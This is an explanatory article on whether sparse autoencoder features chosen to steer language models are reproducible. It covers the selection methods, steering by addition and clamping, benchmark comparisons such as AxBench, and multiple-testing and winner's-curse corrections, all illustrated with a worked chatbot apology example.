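# How reproducible are the sparse autoencoder features chosen to steer language models?

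## How a steering feature is chosen, and four things that might be reproduced

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, which most papers call a feature and some call a latent. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in code. To steer a model, researchers push its internal state along one feature's direction while it generates text, and the output often shifts toward the feature's subject.

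The full set of features in an SAE, called its dictionary, usually has tens of thousands of members and sometimes millions. A researcher who wants to change a particular behaviour searches the dictionary for a few promising features, tries those, and publishes the one that works best. Whether a second researcher would get the same result depends on what "the same result" means, and the possible meanings only become clear once the reader knows how the search works.

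### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's open models, the list has 4,096 entries, so it can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, bases its use of SAEs on two hypotheses about that space. The first is that concepts correspond to directions in it. The second is that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are true, individual entries in the list mean little, and finding the concepts requires recovering the directions.

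Let $x$ be the activation at one token and $m$ the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder of the SAE turns $x$ into one number per feature, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from those numbers:

$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of its inputs to zero. The number $z_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make this loss small on average over a great many tokens:

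$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty $S$ that grows with the number of active features or with how strongly they are active, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction quality and sparsity. Without some pressure toward sparsity, a network with more features than dimensions could copy its input perfectly using features that are individually meaningless.

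SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. The ReLU version sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the feature activations. The penalty also shrinks the activations that survive, which is unwanted. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes values below it, and penalises the number of active features. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for SAEs.

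Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features therefore left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and a steering method has to handle that remainder somehow.

### Two ways to steer

In a hypothetical case, a shop's chatbot apologizes too often. An analyst who wants to fix this has an SAE with 16,384 features for one of the model's middle layers. Feature 5127 seems related to apologies.

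The simpler method, addition, replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha d_f$ at every token, where $f$ is the chosen feature and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ promotes the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

The other method, clamping, fixes the feature's activation at a set value. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, overwrite one feature's activation inside the reconstruction, and put the error back unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the same procedure as equations, and because the decoder is a plain sum, these collapse into one line:

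$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + (\alpha - z_f(x))\,d_f + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - z_f(x))\,d_f$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so clamping is addition with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was on each token. Suppose feature 5127 has activation 9 on the token "sorry" and 0 on the next token. Adding it with strength −8 shifts the model's activation vector on both tokens by −8 times $d_{5127}$. Clamping it at −8 shifts the first by −17 times that direction and the second by −8 times. The two methods have the same effect on tokens where the feature is inactive.

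A steering strength means little unless the paper gives its units. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the training texts. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and at around 100 the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) scales strength to the typical length of the activation vector, and so uses values of up to 1,000 on a Qwen model and up to 10 on a Llama model. Papers also differ in what they mean by "clamp". In the procedure above, clamping a feature at 0 deletes it, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses the word for adding a multiple of the feature's output to that output, so a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

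### The search, from texts to a winner

Most searches begin by comparing texts that show the behaviour with texts that do not. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cites eight papers from 2025 alone that build steering directions this way. The chatbot's analyst collects four replies that apologise and four that do not. Real searches are often much bigger. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen were looking for the philosophical tone small models adopt when someone asks what fascinates them. They drew 4,000 completions from one model, half to introspective questions and half to requests such as one for a soup recipe. Other searches are small, and Templeton and colleagues found several of the features they steered with from one or two example texts.

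Next the analyst runs every text through the model and the encoder, then averages each feature's activations over the tokens to get one number per text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, instead take the highest value in each text, so that long texts do not dilute a brief, strong response. The analyst gets averages like these for three of the 16,384 features.

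| Feature | Four apologetic replies | Four other replies | Difference of means | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 6, 8, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5127 | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 9040 | 12, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 6 | 1.3 |

By the plain difference of means, feature 9040 comes first. It is also the most erratic of the three, silent on one apologetic reply and loud on an ordinary one. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the typical spread within the groups:

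$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+ - 1)(s_i^{+})^2 + (n_- - 1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}$$

The bars mark the means of feature $i$ over texts with the behaviour ($+$) and without it ($-$), $s_i^{+}$ and $s_i^{-}$ are the standard deviations within each group, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of texts. For feature 211, the two variances are 8/3 and 4/3, the pooled variance is 2, and $d$ is 5/1.41, or about 3.5. Feature 9040 drops from first place to last because the score has changed, while the data are the same. A selection rule consists of a score and a cut-off. For example, Ma and colleagues rank features by Cohen's $d$ and keep the top 100.

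A high rank does not show what the feature responds to. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature that merely detects the word "wait" can rank near the top if the texts that show step-by-step reasoning contain that word more often. With 16,384 candidates and eight texts, some features will also score well by luck.

So the analyst reads the labels of the top features. Dictionaries are too big for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. In *Group-SAE* (2024), one model receives twenty short passages, ten that activate the feature and ten random ones, and writes an explanation. A second model then scores the explanation in two ways. In detection, it uses the explanation to judge which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges single tokens. With the scoring prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the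 model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every mark fits the explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen don't use a model to write explanations. They match features to the topic tags that users had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. An analyst can also start from the labels and skip the contrast. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's release of SAEs for seven of its models, lists this as the second main route to a steering feature.

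In the chatbot case, feature 9040 is labelled "late or missing deliveries". Three of the four apologetic replies were about lost parcels, so the analyst rules it out. The analyst keeps feature 211, labelled "courteous replies to customers", and feature 5127, labelled "expressions of apology".

These labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they don't show what happens when someone turns the feature up or down. Templeton and colleagues grant that a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function in the model. The next step is therefore to steer with the shortlisted features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here that this step is necessary. It set AI agents to find features for twenty concepts in a published dictionary of 131,072 features. The agents could measure activations but could not steer. On telling texts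 about the concept from other texts, the best agent scored 92.91 out of 100, close to the 98.92 of reference features picked by experts. On how much steering brought the concept into the output, the best agent scored 31.47 out of 100 and the experts 57.75. Part of this gap is expected, because some of the reference features came from public collections of steering presets. Still, features that were almost as good as the experts' at separating texts were much less effective for steering.

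The analyst tries both features on ten prompts at strengths of −4, −8 and −16, and counts the replies that contain the word "sorry". Without steering, there are seven. Feature 211 lowers the count to four at best. Feature 5127 lowers it to one at −8, but at −16 the replies turn to gibberish. Careful studies tune the strength on separate prompts from those used for the final measurement. Tan and colleagues set it on five prompts that they left out of the final test. Jørgensen and Hansen try twenty strengths for each feature, choose the best on some of their prompts and score it on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Our analyst does neither, and reports that steering with feature 5127 cuts apologies from seven replies in ten to one in ten. The write-up omits the other 16,383 features and the five other combinations of feature and strength. The figure also comes from the same ten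 prompts that the analyst used to choose the feature and strength.

### Four meanings of "reproducible"

A second analyst who sets out to reproduce this finding could be checking any of four things.

One thing that might be reproduced is the feature's direction. Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a different random seed gives a different dictionary. To look for feature 5127 in a retrained SAE, the second analyst compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions pointing the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is 0.7 or above. By that standard, if feature 12806 in the new dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the old feature 5127, the direction has been reproduced under a different number. They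 also estimate each feature's seed stability, which is the probability that a retrained SAE contains a match for it.

Another thing that might be reproduced is the selection of the feature. Repeating the search with the same texts and dictionary shows only that the software works. A more useful test changes something that could reasonably have been different from the start, such as the eight texts, the dictionary or the person reading the labels. The selection can change even when the original direction reappears in a retrained dictionary. For example, the same selection rule might rank some feature 730, which has no counterpart in the old dictionary, ahead of 12806. The second analyst would then publish feature 730, and the two papers would present different directions as the feature for apologies.

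A third is whether the measured effect holds on held-out prompts, which were not used to rank features, choose one or set its strength. The first two checks don't test this directly, because adding the first analyst's vector $d_{5127}$ has the same effect on the model whatever a second SAE contains. A direction that no retrained SAE matches could still cut the apologies on forty new prompts from 28 to 6, while one that returns under every seed and wins every search might cut them only to 22. In the second case, much of the original drop from seven to one would have been specific to the ten prompts used to choose the feature and its strength.

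The last is whether the label describes what the feature does. Suppose the effect is reproduced on the new prompts and "sorry" almost disappears, but the chatbot now writes "we regret the delay", and feature 5127 also fires on "the sorry state of the roads". The label "expressions of apology" is then wrong, even though the effect was reproduced, because the feature tracks a word. Ronge and colleagues found a real case in a public dictionary for Llama 3.1. A feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", and when they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A label can also fit at one steering strength and fail at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with a feature whose top texts were disclaimers about being an AI. At a moderate positive strength, the model stopped giving the disclaimer and wrote like a contemplative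 philosopher, though only a minority of those outputs were fully coherent.

Which check matters depends on the claim. A company that only wants fewer apologies from this one model needs the effect to hold on new prompts, but doesn't need the other checks. Someone who claims that feature 5127 is the model's representation of apologising needs the label to fit. If the direction disappears when the SAE is retrained, they also need to explain why.

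Research groups have released SAEs for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and papers cite features from them by number. Ronge and colleagues write (18/9463) for a coffee feature at layer 18, and anyone who downloads the same file gets exactly the same direction and can check a calculation. But the number is only a position in that file. SAEs trained separately put their features in different orders, which is why *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports its steering tests as overall statistics for each SAE and does not pair up features that share a number. If the second analyst looks up feature 5127 in the chatbot's published SAE, adds it at −8 and runs the original ten prompts, "sorry" will again turn up in one reply out of ten, give or take the randomness of text generation. This repeat reuses the first paper's SAE, choice of feature, prompts and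 label, so it tests none of the four.

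## First view: a feature that changes behaviour has passed the test that matters

Many researchers who steer with SAE features care far more about whether steering with a feature changes what the model writes than about the other three checks. If steering reliably changes the output, they argue, it doesn't much matter how the analyst found the feature or whether a retrained SAE would contain it.

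### What an intervention adds to a correlation

A search through activations only finds correlations, whereas steering is an experiment. The researcher keeps the prompt and the model's weights fixed, changes one thing, and observes the output. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use steering to check that a unit's label is more than a quirk of the dataset, since a unit can seem to mean different things in different collections of texts.

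Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a formal version of the argument in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ordinary text moves a model's activations in only some directions, and steering may push them in a direction that ordinary text does not. Suppose two entries of the activation are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry then predicts the output perfectly. An analyst who relies on that correlation will expect raising the first entry by 1 to raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. No amount of ordinary text would reveal the mistake, because the two entries are equal in all of it.

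The quantity that Guo and colleagues want researchers to estimate instead is the average first-order effect of the intervention:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the activation, $F(H)$ is the model's log-probability for the answer, and $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes. The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive $F$ is to small changes in each entry of $H$, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues deleted single features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, and recorded whether the answer became more or less likely. Where deletion had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the correlations was right in 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it uses only the last token. It predicts no change for a feature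 that is inactive there, and the researchers count that as a miss.

In one example, chosen after the overall results were known, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Deleting the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Gradients don't replace steering experiments, though. When Guo and colleagues pushed a feature to five times its highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features. Anyone who plans to steer that strongly has to test the effect at that strength.

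None of this reasoning requires the feature to appear in a second dictionary. Similarly, a chemist who finds a drug by screening a library of compounds needs a clinical trial, but doesn't need to find the same compound in a second library.

### Input scores and output scores

If the effect is what counts, it makes sense to select features by their effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose a cheap way to do so. They start by asking which tokens a feature's direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output. The technique is known as the logit lens:

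$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

$W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and LN is the normalisation step just before it. The feature's list, $L_i$, contains the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that set the feature off. From each of 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature, Arad and colleagues take the token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, the score is the fraction of them that appear on the list:

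$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_i\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature scores 0.82 if it peaks on one of its listed tokens in 37 of 45 texts. Computing the score requires no new runs of the model, because Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, already stores the texts and activations.

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers raise the feature's activation from $a_i$ to $a_i + 10\,a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then look for the listed token that the model now ranks highest. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

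$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

After a neutral prompt the unsteered term is close to zero, so a single forward pass is enough to compute the score. Suppose the chatbot's model has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and amplifying feature 5127 makes "sorry" the most likely next token, with probability 0.6. The score is then about 0.6. If the best listed token for feature 211, "kindly", reaches only rank 2,500, with probability 0.00002, the bracketed rank term is still 0.99 and the score is about 0.00002. The rank hardly affects the score, which in practice is the probability of the best listed token. The score also measures only the effect of amplifying a feature, whereas the chatbot's analyst wants to turn one down.

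Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. One of the paper's examples fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a sentence after "primary". Another example, with "hair" at the top of its list, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

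Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both were low. This fits the usual view that early layers represent what the text says and late layers determine what comes next. The way the scores are defined probably also contributes to the pattern. A feature that promotes "hair" is most useful one token earlier, on a word such as "her", and "her" isn't on its list. A few features do score high on both, but they tend to promote words that often appear with their top token. For example, one with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses".

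To test whether the output score predicts steering, the researchers had the models continue 50 short openings while steering with each feature, and counted the listed tokens in each text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with output scores above 0.9. Discarding features at random made no difference. Part of the gain comes from depth, since keeping only features from the later layers raised the average to about 0.8. The output score and the success measure also depend on tokens from the same list, which accounts for another part of the gain.

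*From Input to Output* (2026) finds that in middle layers, neither the texts that activate a feature nor the logit lens reliably describes what the feature does to the output. The paper therefore bases its output score on the tokens whose probabilities change when the feature's activation increases.

### AxBench, and what has changed since

Arad and colleagues were responding to a result that had badly damaged the case for SAE steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared about a dozen ways of making Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. It tested 500 concepts per layer, taken from Neuronpedia's feature labels. A language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 and an answer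 with any zero gets 0. Five of the ten instructions for each concept were used to choose the steering strength, and the other five to measure the result.

Averaged over four layers in two models, prompting scored 0.894. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615. Steering along the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165.

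Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the SAEs' results by using labelled data to choose, for each concept, the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The average AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. One would expect this if a feature's activation and its effect on the model's output are separate properties.

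Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with high output scores.

| Method | Measured by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

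The two- to threefold improvement they report comes from comparing the last row with the third. But their own unfiltered features also scored much higher than those of Wu and colleagues, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because a language model's judgements are unstable. Filtering multiplied their own unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the prompting and LoRA averages include all 500. The higher average doesn't help a user who needs one of the missing concepts.

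AxBench's ranking is almost two years old, and later work has revised parts of it. Wu and colleagues had themselves blamed part of the SAEs' poor showing on the quality of the automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with users' topic tags and tuned the steering strength for each feature. SAE steering then matched AxBench's figure for LoRA on several of their Stack Exchange forums, though prompting still did better. Removing the output score from their selection rule reduced performance only slightly, which surprised them because the remaining steps use only activations.

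This is hard to reconcile with AxBench's failed attempt to select features by activation. I think the most likely explanation is that the two studies choose different things.

Jørgensen and Hansen keep the 50 best matches between any feature and any tag, so they choose the concept and the feature together. AxBench chooses the concept first, as does anyone who wants to change a particular behaviour.

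Recent comparisons with the difference of average activations have also been more favourable to SAE features. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with an SAE feature improved reasoning more than steering with the difference of averages in every model tested, and carried over better to a second benchmark. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, built steering vectors from many SAE features at once. On Llama-2-7B, the best existing selection rule they tested steered sentiment successfully 66% of the time, compared with 45% for the difference of averages. On Gemma-2-2B the margins were small, and on one of the three tasks the difference of averages beat all four existing SAE methods.

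Some methods now beat prompting too. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, vectors made from 100 SAE features outperformed a written instruction on five of the seven kinds of question that Gemma-2-9B was meant to ask. However, each steered score is the best from 34 settings, and the instruction had no such settings to tune. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that a prompt shifts a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method that doesn't use an SAE to imitate this, and its best versions compare well with prompting on AxBench.

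So single SAE features remain a weaker tool than a good prompt on this benchmark. That matters to someone choosing a tool, but much less to the causal argument, which only requires that steering change the model's behaviour compared with no steering. Jørgensen and Hansen accept both points. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, of limited use in production but valuable in research for checking what a feature does.

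### Predicting steerability before steering

Two studies from 2026 examine whether useful features can be identified before anyone steers with them. If so, that supports the first view, because an analyst could choose features on grounds independent of a particular test's result.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, define a feature's steerability as the smallest strength that raises the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compare this with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which measures how crowded its surroundings are. The idea is that steering a feature also moves the model along its neighbours' directions. If a neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the chosen feature, adding the feature at strength 5 also pushes the model by 2 along the neighbour's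 direction. When the neighbours also increase refusal, these effects add up.

Features in crowded surroundings did need less strength. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B the rank correlation was −0.55, where −1 would mean that the more crowded feature always needs less. In Gemma-2-2B it was −0.29 at layer 20, −0.51 at layer 22 and indistinguishable from zero at layer 24. On Llama 3.1 it was no stronger than −0.22, and on Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that reached the threshold. Geometry is also little help in predicting how much strength a feature needs, as opposed to how features rank. Because Khan and colleagues had first discarded features that failed a check modelled on the output score, their result mostly helps to separate features that already work into those that need less strength and those that need more.

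*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) predicts how cleanly a feature steers, using two measures. Stability is how consistently steering shifts the next-token scores in the same direction across different texts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move, relative to the size of the effect. Duan measured both for 300 features in each of four models and fitted a predictor to some of the features, using the geometry of the dictionary and other statistics available without steering. The predictor ranked features it had not been fitted to, and Duan steered with the top and bottom groups on new texts.

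In GPT-2, the features with the best predictions were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and caused less collateral change (3.5 against 4.0). Only collateral change improved in Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2-2B (from 0.450 to 0.433 in Gemma), and only stability improved in Pythia-70M. The most informative statistic differed between models, so an analyst would have to fit a new predictor for each model.

In Duan's GPT-2 data, crowded features disturbed more of the later layer. In the Gemma data of Khan and colleagues, crowded features were easier to steer, and the neighbours of easy features pointed about 3.4 times more strongly toward refusal than those of hard ones. Neither study measured both patterns in the same model. If they do occur in the same model, a quick steering test will favour features that also affect their neighbours, and some of the effect an analyst credits to one feature will come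 from those neighbours.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

When steering with feature 5127 reduces the chatbot's apologies, the experiment shows that this direction, at this strength, changed this model's output on these prompts. The analyst needs a separate control to find out whether a random direction of the same length would have done as much. Readers also can't tell from the result whether the analyst tried one direction or ten thousand.

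Fast interventions make this problem more pressing. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds on one graphics processor to compute an output score. At that rate, an analyst can intervene on all 16,384 features in the chatbot's dictionary in a little over 27 hours and keep the one with the largest effect. Each run is a proper causal experiment, but the analyst now also uses the results to choose the feature, so the published effect is the largest of 16,384.

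## Second view: picking the best of thousands overstates the evidence

Critics of single-feature steering results accept that steering is an experiment, but they argue that a result is weaker evidence when the feature is the best of 16,384 than when it was chosen in advance. The best of many noisy measurements is usually also a lucky one. Luck can make a useless feature look effective or an effective feature look stronger than it is, and these two errors need different remedies.

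### Useless features that pass the test

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature has no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so on average one in twenty features with no effect passes. If none of the 16,384 features in the chatbot's dictionary affected apologies and the analyst tested them all, about 819 would pass. A few of these would very likely have labels about politeness or regret, and the analyst could write up any of them.

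The best-known demonstration of this problem is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small cube of the scan, for a change in signal during the photographs. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance, and because neighbouring voxels share noise, false positives tend to form clusters that look like active brain regions. After either of two standard corrections for multiple testing, no voxel passed, even at an allowed error rate of 25%.

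Many brain-imaging researchers skipped this correction at the time. For the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked papers in five journals and found that only 60–75% had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had done so.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the cut-off by the number of tests $m$. If every feature is useless, then

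$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} P\left(p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \le m \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so this holds no matter how the tests depend on each other. For 16,384 tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is about 0.000003. An effect must be about 4.7 standard errors from zero to reach it, compared with about 2 for a single test.

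Small experiments can't reach such a cut-off. In the chatbot case, suppose that steering removed "sorry" from six of the ten replies and added it to none. If the feature did nothing, each reply that changed would be equally likely to gain or lose the word, so the chance that all six lost it is (1/2)⁶, or about 0.016. That is below 0.05 but above 0.008, the Bonferroni cut-off for the six combinations of feature and strength that the analyst tried. Correcting for just six tests is right only because the analyst had ranked the features on other texts. An analyst who steered with all 16,384 features on these ten prompts would need a p-value of about 0.000003, but the smallest possible with ten prompts is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. Reaching the cut-off would take at least 19 prompts, all changing in the same direction.

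Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive. That is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants a shortlist to study further and can tolerate a few duds. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with $kq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable rate. It then finds the last position at which the p-value is at or below this limit, and keeps every feature up to that position. Here are eight invented p-values with $q$ = 0.05:

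| Position | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01875 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.03125 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.0375 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.04375 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.05 | no | no |

The procedure keeps four features. The feature in position 3 misses its own limit but stays because the one in position 4 passes. Without a correction, the analyst would keep five features. With the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/8 = 0.00625, the analyst would keep only one.

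The guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, and it applies only to the list as a whole. If the procedure keeps 40 features, about two of them may be false. If an analyst then publishes only the three with the most interesting labels, the guarantee doesn't apply to those three.

### Why the winner's effect is too large

Even if the chosen feature really does change the behaviour, the measured size of its effect is likely to be too high, and significance tests don't address this problem. Bennett and colleagues make the same distinction for brain scans. Voxels whose noise happens to raise their signal are more likely to be selected, so the average signal of the selected voxels looks stronger than it is.

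In the usual model, which Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, take as their first example, the measured effect of feature $i$ is its true effect plus random noise:

$$y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise averages out to zero over repeated studies if a feature is chosen in advance, but not if it is chosen for having the largest $y_i$, because a high $\varepsilon_i$ makes a feature more likely to be chosen. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives this bias from the shape of the maximum function. The expected maximum of several noisy measurements is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values, and normally larger with real noise.

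The size of the bias depends on how large the largest of many random draws tends to be. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. If 1,000 features have no effect and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which is roughly the noise in a percentage measured on 150 prompts, the top-scoring feature will appear to change the behaviour by about 13 points on average.

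Now let the features differ. Suppose their true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau = 4$ points, and the noise has $\sigma = 4$ as before. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$, and the winner measures about 3.24 × 5.7, or 18 points. To find what it is truly worth, we need the average true effect of a feature with a given measurement:

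$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid y_i] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, y_i$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half. If the noise is independent across features, the other measurements add no information about this feature's true effect, so the formula also holds for the winner. It is truly worth about 9 points. The same calculation for other levels of noise gives:

| Spread of true effects | Noise | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect |
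|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 18.3 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many prompts. Less noise improves both the estimate and the choice, because a weaker feature is less likely to rank first by luck. The best of the 1,000 features is truly worth about 13 points, so with noise of 4, the analyst overstates the chosen feature by 9 points and also misses a feature worth 4 points more. Berman and colleagues call that second loss regret. Correcting the estimate afterwards doesn't reduce regret, because it depends only on which feature the analyst picks.

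Searching a larger dictionary finds a better feature on average, but the published effect is still twice the true one. With 16,384 features instead of 1,000, the expected maximum rises only from 3.24 to about 4.0 standard deviations. The top feature then has a measured effect of about 22 points and a true effect of about 11.

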